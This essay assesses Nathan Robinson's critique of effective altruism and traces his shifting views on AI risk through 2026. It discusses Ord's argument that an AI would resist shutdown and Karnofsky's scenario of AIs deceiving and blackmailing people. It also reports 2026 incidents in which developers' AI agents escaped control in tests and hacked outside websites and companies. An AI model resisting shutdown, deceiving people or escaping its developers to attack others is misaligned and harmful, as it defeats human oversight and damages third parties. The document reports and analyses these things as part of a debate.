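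Robinson's criticism is stronger on jobs that do serious harm. In an academic paper, MacAskill considered someone who could earn the most, and so give the most, at a petrochemical company. He argued that the company's emissions were no reason to refuse the job if whoever took it instead would cause the same emissions. Robinson points out that the same reasoning would justify working as a concentration camp guard. MacAskill calls that "reprehensible" and jobs in fossil fuels or the arms industry merely "morally controversial", but Robinson finds no clear principle separating the two.

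Chappell would limit earning to give to permissible careers and regards the hard cases as a distraction. This works for the law student, since few people think corporate law is impermissible. It doesn't help with the petrochemical job, an example MacAskill himself raised, because the dispute there is about whether the work is permissible.

Robinson's other example was Sam Bankman-Fried, a crypto billionaire whom 80,000 Hours had profiled favourably. Robinson described his exchange, FTX, as a business "helping people commit fraud". In November 2022 FTX declared bankruptcy, and Robinson added an update to the essay. He reported that Bankman-Fried had lost 94 per cent of his net worth in a day, that federal authorities were investigating, and that the collapse might be a major blow to the movement's funding. According to *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an article in Radical Philosophy,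 MacAskill had advised Bankman-Fried to earn to give in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate. FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation. Mounk's *The Problem with Effective Altruism* recounts that Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence.

The scandal does little to discredit the advice the law student received, because nobody thinks fraud is a permissible career. But it suggests a danger in the reasoning, since someone who believes his profits save lives has a strong motive to excuse how he makes them. Robinson did not foresee the fraud that sank FTX, but he was right to distrust crypto in general.

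### Taxes, unions and Berkey's reply

Robinson argues for taxing Wall Street. He writes that "taking rich people's money by force" and putting it to use achieves much more than relying on a few do-gooders to work there for thirty years and keep their promises to donate.

He is right about scale. A tax that took $10,000 a year from each of 100,000 high earners would raise $1 billion, or ten thousand times the law student's donation. But the government wouldn't spend it all on mosquito nets. Foreign aid has typically taken about 1 per cent of the US federal budget. If 1 per cent of the new revenue went to aid as effective as GiveWell's charities, that would be $10 million a year. To match one year of her donations, a year of campaigning would have to raise the tax's chance of passing by one percentage point, or by a tenth of a point if the tax lasted ten years. This estimate undervalues the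 tax, because the other 99 per cent could pay for housing or health care at home, but even a tenth of a point is a lot for one campaigner.

Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) quotes a related point from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who defends EA as an imperfect but useful tool. He observes that most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, so giving up on the movement would abandon some of the people who suffer most. A national tax does not by itself move that wealth to poorer countries.

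Robinson's larger complaint is that the movement's leaders hardly think about politics, and he points to the advice at the end of their books. The only political step in Peter Singer's seven-point plan against world poverty in *The Life You Can Save* is to write to a national representative about foreign aid. MacAskill's four suggestions in *Doing Good Better* are to give regularly, plan how to live as an effective altruist, join the community's mailing list and tell other people. Neither *Doing Good Better* nor Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* mentions Fight for 15 or Justice for Janitors, two campaigns by low-paid American workers.

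The philosopher Brian Berkey had already answered this kind of objection in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017). He argued that if political reform would help the poor more than donations do, effective altruists should work for it, by their own principles. A critic who says reform would help more therefore disagrees with them about the facts. To disagree with their principles, the critic would have to say that people should support reform even when it is likely to do less good, which is much harder to defend.

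In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), Jeff McMahan found such critiques "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument". Berkey borrows McMahan's comparison to a doctor, whom nobody blames for treating wounded soldiers instead of working to end war. Berkey told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication, that if millions of people were already committed to reforming the world economy, joining them might well do more good than donating. But he argues that when success is unlikely, people have to take the odds into account. He also found something puzzling about a person who would vote for much higher taxes but wouldn't give the same money away voluntarily.

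Robinson names Berkey in the essay, grants the point, and agrees that someone could be a socialist effective altruist. He then criticises the "actually-existing" movement rather than the principle. By this he means the movement's public intellectuals, organisations and discussion groups, and he says that it doesn't take social movements seriously.

This is a legitimate way to argue. In *The Slippery Utilitarian*, Ben Kuhn, a supporter of effective altruism, accepts that evidence for a better strategy can't refute the bare principle. But he adds that effective altruism is also a group of people trying to act on the principle, and they can get that wrong. Chappell, by contrast, thinks that critics of EA "as it actually exists" tend to caricature a varied movement, and that the interesting question is whether some version of the project is worth pursuing. That may be the interesting question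 for a philosopher, but anyone deciding whether to join or fund the movement needs to know what its members do.

However, once Robinson makes the dispute about the actual movement, he needs evidence of what it does, and his is thin, drawn mostly from a few books and the 80,000 Hours website. Berkey notes that *Doing Good Better* discusses criminal justice reform and that Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, worked on several areas of US policy. These examples don't refute Robinson's narrower claim about mass movements, because funding policy work is different from building a union.

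A more careful version of the criticism is about effective altruists' methods. They usually ask how much good one more person or dollar would do, and expect the answer to shrink as a cause gets crowded. Strikes and mass movements can work the other way, since the first hundred strikers may achieve nothing until another hundred join them. Antonin Broi argues in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that effective altruists are prone to overlook causes of this kind. Robinson makes the same point in a footnote, complaining that 80,000 Hours steers people away from projects in which "together we can collectively make a huge difference". Chappell replies that large funders would happily pay for such a project if someone showed them good evidence. Crary (2024) thinks effective altruists lack the means to judge justice movements at all, and so aren't entitled to call them ineffective. But if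 nobody can estimate what a movement will achieve, its supporters can't know that it does more good than mosquito nets either.

### Longtermism

Robinson accepts that future people matter, and asks who else socialists are supposed to be building a better world for. But he objects to the view that people should create as many happy lives as possible. MacAskill uses this view to make a moral case for settling space, and Bostrom imagines colonising the universe and running huge numbers of simulated people on computers. Robinson thinks this would make humanity "a kind of cancer on the universe".

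He also fears that weighing trillions of future lives leads people to neglect those alive now, because poverty and housing then matter only as far as they affect the chance of extinction. 80,000 Hours put artificial intelligence at the top of its priorities and ranked climate change lower, partly because even extreme warming seemed unlikely to kill everyone and partly because the world already spent more than $640 billion a year on tackling it. Robinson credits the organisation with warning about pandemics long before Covid, but regrets that it cared most about those that would kill everyone.

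Effective altruists complained online that Robinson's essay quoted MacAskill, Bostrom and others out of context. The complaint is partly right about the most damaging quotation, which comes from a paper by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. They wrote that in evaluating actions "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. Robinson quotes them accurately and includes the next sentence, which is no milder: short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". But Greaves and MacAskill were defending what they call strong longtermism. Robinson leaves out that label and uses the passage to show where longtermism in general leads, although many longtermists hold only that the far future is one key priority among others.

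Robinson also repeats a passage that Torres had quoted from the 2013 dissertation of Nick Beckstead, an early longtermist. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", because people in rich countries do more to shape the future. Robinson keeps the condition, which matters because saving a life costs much less in a poor country. In the 2023 interview, Torres dropped it and said that longtermists should prioritise saving lives in rich countries.

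Chappell defends the underlying idea by saying that most people who care about global poverty agree that a child's life matters just as much on another continent, and he sees no reason to treat distance in time differently. He is more moderate than the longtermists Robinson attacks, since he allows extra weight for people who already exist. But he insists that new happy lives have some value, because otherwise a future utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock.

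Robinson comes close to accepting that consequence. "Let the manatees have the planet, I say!" he jokes, then explains that he cares more about good lives for the people who do exist than about humanity continuing forever. Many people share that intuition, but it gives him less reason to dismiss work on extinction than he supposes, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone now alive. Chappell cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that reducing such risks is probably worth the cost for the sake of living people alone.

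In practice, the movement also still funds help for people alive today. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced new money for global health in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), on top of more than $1 billion it had already committed. It believes its funding has saved over 100,000 lives. Torres acknowledged to Robinson that a number of longtermists give to fight poverty, but said the worry was what the ideology implies if people take it seriously. That is a reasonable worry about a doctrine, but Robinson had said he was judging the movement as it exists.

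### Socialism as the alternative

Robinson ends the essay by inviting effective altruists to leave the movement and join the left. "There's already a form of effective altruism, and it's called socialism", he writes. He told Torres in the Current Affairs interview that he is a socialist because he is a "lowercase effective altruist", someone who cares about other people and tries to help them effectively. In a footnote to the essay, he suggests, "only partly" tongue in cheek, that effective altruists prove their sincerity by writing large cheques to his magazine.

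Robinson recommends socialism because it needs no repugnant arguments and welcomes everyone, especially people whom capitalism has harmed. These qualities are attractive, but they don't show that socialism does more good than the alternatives. Chappell thinks such evidence could exist. For example, someone who believes that civil rights activism has vastly improved society could cite that record to argue for supporting similar activism today. Robinson could have drawn on his 2019 book, which praised the socialists who ran Milwaukee for cutting infant mortality, but *Defective Altruism* doesn't try to compare the good socialism does with that of the alternatives.

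Berkey also points out that large reforms take a long time, particularly when powerful people oppose them, so many of those who benefit will not be the people who are poor today. This is especially awkward for Robinson because he accuses longtermists of passing over people who are suffering now for the sake of a better future. A socialist who declines to buy mosquito nets in order to work for the end of capitalism is open to a milder form of the same charge. Doing both, as Berkey recommends, would avoid the charge, and Robinson's socialism is compatible with donating.

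In the interview, Robinson raised a good objection to his and Torres's own position. He said a longtermist would reply that they had shown where the premises lead but not what was wrong with the conclusions. Torres answered that nobody can predict the far future well enough to steer it, and that failing to create a happy person is not a harm comparable to a death. Robinson preferred to reject maximising altogether ("Don't maximize; get the right amount!") and proposed thinking about justice between generations instead.

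This argument works against people who want ever more of one thing, such as population or economic growth. It works less well against a utilitarian, who would say the right amount is whatever does the most good. Robinson also suggested leaving the very distant future to later generations, once this one has dealt with poverty and climate change. That is sensible for most problems, but if humanity went extinct, there would be no later generation to take over.

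## What he has written about artificial intelligence

*Defective Altruism* discussed artificial intelligence, the top item on 80,000 Hours' list of priorities, only near the end. Robinson found it revealing that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had moved from helping poor people to planning for advanced AI because "the stakes are just that high". Robinson thought Karnofsky had given up proven poverty relief to fight Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films.

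In Robinson's summary of the case for worrying about AI, computers keep getting more powerful, so they will soon be as intelligent as people. They may then improve themselves until they are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. If people have programmed them badly, nobody will be able to stop them from taking over. Robinson admitted that he found it hard to present this argument fairly because he thought it "so unpersuasive and stupid".

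### Why he dismissed the extinction argument

People who worry about AI often say that the world should have controlled nuclear weapons before anyone built one. Robinson's most substantial argument is his reply that the physicists who believed in the bomb could explain how to make it, whereas nobody has shown that superintelligence is possible. In a footnote he cites the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, who calls theories about minds emerging from technology untestable. In another he rejects 80,000 Hours' claim that a powerful enough computer should be able to simulate a human brain, arguing that this would require a far more detailed understanding of the brain than we have.

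The history of the atomic bomb supports Robinson's argument less than he thinks. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but he did not know which element could sustain one until chemists discovered the fission of uranium more than five years later. He was right to worry in the meantime, even though he couldn't have told anyone how to build a bomb. In his footnote about the brain, Robinson also overlooks how developers make modern AI. They train a network on vast amounts of data, adjusting it until its outputs improve, and often cannot explain how the result works. They can therefore make progress without understanding the brain. Still, Robinson could fairly say in 2022 that nobody had shown this method would lead to superintelligence.

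He also objects that scenarios and guesses are not evidence. He quotes Karnofsky imagining AIs that recruit human allies through deception and blackmail, and the philosopher Toby Ord explaining why an AI would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Robinson calls this dystopian fiction and says its writers support it with "made-up meaningless probabilities".

He has a point about the probabilities. A 2 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance a thousand times smaller means 160,000. The calculation is of little use to a writer who can't tell which figure is closer. But Ord's passage is an argument rather than a story. A system built to collect as much reward as possible can't collect any once it is off, so it has a reason to stay on, whatever the reward is for. Robinson doesn't discuss whether real AI systems pursue reward so single-mindedly,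 which a critic could deny and researchers could test.

He writes that, "worst of all", the fear of extinction distracts people from the problems computers will actually cause. He expected convincing fakes, easier access to dangerous weapons, and artists losing work to image generators. He had also already written about the US military's plans for "autonomous drone swarms". This objection depends on the previous two, because a real risk of extinction would not be a distraction. Worrying about extinction may not distract people much from the other problems anyway. For example, a law protecting employees who report dangerous products could help with both.

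Finally, Robinson cited Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced her out over a paper on how its AI projects could reinforce injustice. When he voiced scepticism about a "hypothetical superintelligent computer monster", she told him he was correct and that "what they're selling is bullshit". She listed other dangers, including predictive policing, remote killing, and more efficient oil and gas production.

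Her endorsement is good evidence that some people within the field doubt the danger too. It doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because Stuart Russell, another eminent AI researcher, whose book *Human Compatible* Robinson mentions in the same essay, believes it is. Much of what Gebru told Robinson concerned who funds the movement and whom it flatters, which has no bearing on whether a superintelligence is possible.

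Robinson expected computers to "do things that astonish us within our lifetimes", and he was delighted when an image generator drew him cars in the style of the architect Antoni Gaudí. But he thought machines could keep improving without becoming dangerous, just as pocket calculators beat people at arithmetic without turning on them. The comparison is weak because a calculator gives an answer and stops. An AI that can send messages and run code can do harm without coming to life like the painted portrait in his other analogy.

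### The reply from Bentham's Bulldog

Robinson put the objection more curtly on Twitter, in reply to Garrison Lovely, a journalist who was promoting his own Jacobin article defending a socialist longtermism. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog responded to the tweet in *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, pointing out that nuclear war and five degrees of global warming also sound like science fiction, and that ChatGPT would have too when his parents were children. This is enough to answer the tweet, because it shows that sounding like science fiction doesn't refute a claim.

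It is less effective against the essay. The blogger claims that Robinson has no other counterargument, but the essay also disputes whether anyone can build a superintelligence. To show that it is possible, the blogger cites the "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to match a human brain and when developers will be able to afford it. The report assumes that a machine with the brain's computing power would be able to think. Robinson had already challenged that assumption in his footnote, so the report can't persuade him unless someone defends it first.

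The blogger also cites surveys of AI researchers, but carelessly. He quotes a summary in which they gave a 10 per cent chance to a bad outcome and 5 per cent to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. He later says the average expert puts the risk of AI "wiping us out" at 10 per cent, which doubles the figure. Even so, 5 per cent is alarming, and Robinson could not dismiss the opinions of many specialists while relying on Gebru's. Robinson's essay gave decent grounds for calling the danger unproven in 2022, but he needed a much stronger argument to call it stupid.

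### Automation and music

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Robinson wrote about job losses in *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism*. The Jacobin article opens with his experiments with image generators, which he thought "appear to be genuinely creative", although six months earlier he had written that being unintelligent was a core property of AI.

He argues that the technology itself is not the main problem. Under capitalism people live by selling their labour, so when a machine makes a skill cheap, people with that skill suffer. In a different economy the same machine could spare them drudgery. He proposes an "automation pension", which would let anyone who lost their job to a machine relax for the rest of their life. He writes that everyone would then be praying for their own job to go next.

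The pension example shows that people fear losing their income more than losing their work. But it is only a sketch, and doesn't cover someone who loses half a job to a machine, or a student whose intended trade disappears before they enter it. A government could also fund such a pension by taxing profitable companies without replacing capitalism, so the example doesn't establish that the whole system has to change. Nor does the argument extend to all of the dangers Robinson had named in 2022, since a drone that selects its own targets would be frightening in a socialist country too.

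Current Affairs' *Will AI Enable New Musical Creativity or Undermine Musicians?* (February 2024) is more cheerful. Its first-person author is almost certainly Robinson, who told Lovely about similar experiments later that year. He had used Suno, a music generator, to make a 27-track album called *The Impostor*, although the only instrument he had ever played was the accordion, badly, in middle school. The songs include "U.S. Foreign Policy Is A Menace To The World" and "Amusement Park Full of Skeletons". He rewrote many of the lyrics and rearranged the fragments that Suno produced, but played none of the music himself. He knew that many people would find the result soulless, but wrote, "I just can't prevent myself from feeling joy."

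In the essay, Robinson had no objection to people making interesting songs with AI, but he objected strongly to companies using it to get rid of musicians. He expected live performers to keep some protection, since audiences want to see people play, and thought that writers of radio jingles would probably struggle. He didn't want stricter copyright, because he regards art as a common inheritance. He preferred to guarantee everyone a good standard of living, whether or not they make art.

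### The interview with Garrison Lovely

Robinson's tone had changed a great deal by the autumn of 2024, when he interviewed Lovely for Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 that September. Lovely said the bill would have made companies follow best practices or be liable for the damage their models did.

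Robinson told Lovely that he understood "better than I did, I think, before ChatGPT came out" why someone would pay so much attention to the dangers of AI. He called the matter very serious even for people who doubt how capable AI will become. In the near term, he was most afraid of war. He had watched Elon Musk demonstrate a humanoid robot, and imagined someone giving it a gun and ordering it to exterminate a village, which it would do with "no moral qualms". He also feared engineered pandemics. A malicious person can't yet create a plague in a garage, but he thought this might change if everyone had the equivalent of 100,000 scientists working on their computer.

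Lovely, rather than Robinson, made the argument about losing control. He said that nobody could guarantee control over a system more capable than humans, and that humanity might end up like an anthill in the way of a dam. He added that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on this problem, then disbanded the team within about a year. Robinson neither accepted nor rejected the argument, and turned to Newsom's veto. In both dangers that Robinson himself described, a human gives the orders. He had therefore not taken back what he wrote in 2022 about machines turning on people, though he no longer mocked the idea.

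His politics had not changed, and he said that when bad capitalist incentives create an enormous risk, the state has to step in because hardly anyone else can control a corporation, except perhaps a militant union. He accused Newsom of being blasé about a danger that was "quite real". When Lovely called an agreement between the United States and China utopian, Robinson disagreed, saying that the United States and the Soviet Union had limited their weapons at the height of the Cold War.

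Near the end, Robinson said he saw "few downsides to taking safety seriously", because if the risks never materialised, so much the better. This overlooks Lovely's earlier point that serious safety research would take a large share of a company's computing power and engineers. Lovely replied that companies would cite the race with China as a reason not to slow down. Robinson's remark is also close to the reasoning he had ridiculed in 2022, when he imagined an effective altruist conceding that the chance of disaster was only 2 per cent and asking whether anyone wanted to take it. In 2024 he too was recommending precautions against a danger whose size he said nobody knew.

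### Two claims from 2022, four years on

In *Defective Altruism* Robinson predicted that "within decades" software would write new Beatles songs that nobody could tell from the real ones, and would blend several pieces of music into something that sounded extraordinarily good. Less than 18 months later, he found the voices on his own album "uncannily realistic". In 2025 AI-generated songs reached the American charts for the first time, according to Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, which played one by Xania Monet. Robinson wasn't strictly wrong, since "within decades" allows for an early arrival, but he badly underestimated how fast the technology would improve.

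The amount of AI music has also grown quickly. Ohio University's *Your new favorite band may be AI* (2025) reported that people were uploading more than 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day to Deezer, a French streaming service, nearly twice as many as four months earlier. Josh Antonuccio, who directs the university's School of Media Arts and Studies, said that platforms such as Suno and Udio were generating more than ten songs a second.

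These figures show that songs have become very cheap to make, but not how many people want to hear them or whether a listener could mistake one for a Beatles song.

Robinson's claim that the warnings rested on stories has held up less well. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) described several incidents that summer. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a technology company. Anthropic then disclosed that its own agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki.

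In 2022, Robinson compared fears of this kind to monsters under the bed and told readers to ask for proof before panicking. The hacks are evidence for part of what he doubted, that AI systems can escape their developers' control and attack outsiders.

They are much weaker evidence about extinction. Hacking a website doesn't require a superintelligence, and it falls far short of Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs deceive and blackmail people into helping them take over. A handful of such cases isn't enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and it doesn't meet Robinson's demand for proof that superintelligence is possible. But he can no longer say that warnings about how AI systems might behave come only from stories.

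### The left's argument over AI in 2026

By then, American socialists and others on the left were openly arguing about how much of this to believe. Early in the year, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complained that left-wing intellectuals had dismissed chatbots as glorified autocomplete and so had stopped thinking about what AI might do. It traced this view partly to a 2021 paper, co-written by Gebru, that compared language models to parrots. Robinson's 2022 remark that AI "doesn't understand what it's doing" is in line with that view. But the complaint mostly doesn't apply to him, since he was impressed by the technology's abilities from the start and had written about its effect on jobs by early 2023.

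Transformer named Bernie Sanders as an exception. That August, Sanders wrote to the heads of three leading AI companies to urge a pause, telling them to "stop building machines that humans cannot control" (quoted in Obeidallah, 2026, *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity*). In The Nation in September, Futrelle likewise told readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

On the day Futrelle's article appeared, The Intercept published the opposite case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard (2026) argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and machines of war while executives get rich. Ten days later, Branko Marcetic made a similar argument in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), saying that exaggerating what AI can do has itself caused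 harm by encouraging hospitals and armies to use systems that are not ready. Robinson had made a similar complaint about distraction in 2022.

That September, Robinson's magazine, Current Affairs, took a position between the two camps. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* leaves open whether AI will cause extinction, but says it "clearly risks causing many kinds of catastrophic harms" either way. It asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future. The title turns the executives' own warnings against them, since those who believe the warnings should stop and those who don't are misleading the public. Robinson had already told Lovely in 2024 that he was stunned by an old remark of Sam Altman's, that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime.

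By October, *Current Affairs* had also published *Why We're Banning AI*, illustrated with two giant red men smashing the ChatGPT logo with hammers. The article promised that the magazine would remain "handmade", in line with the ban in its union contract, and urged readers to demand the same of every publication they support. It said the ban was meant to protect human thought and creativity. The 2024 essay had welcomed AI-generated songs as a form of creativity and advised critics to focus on what companies do to workers.
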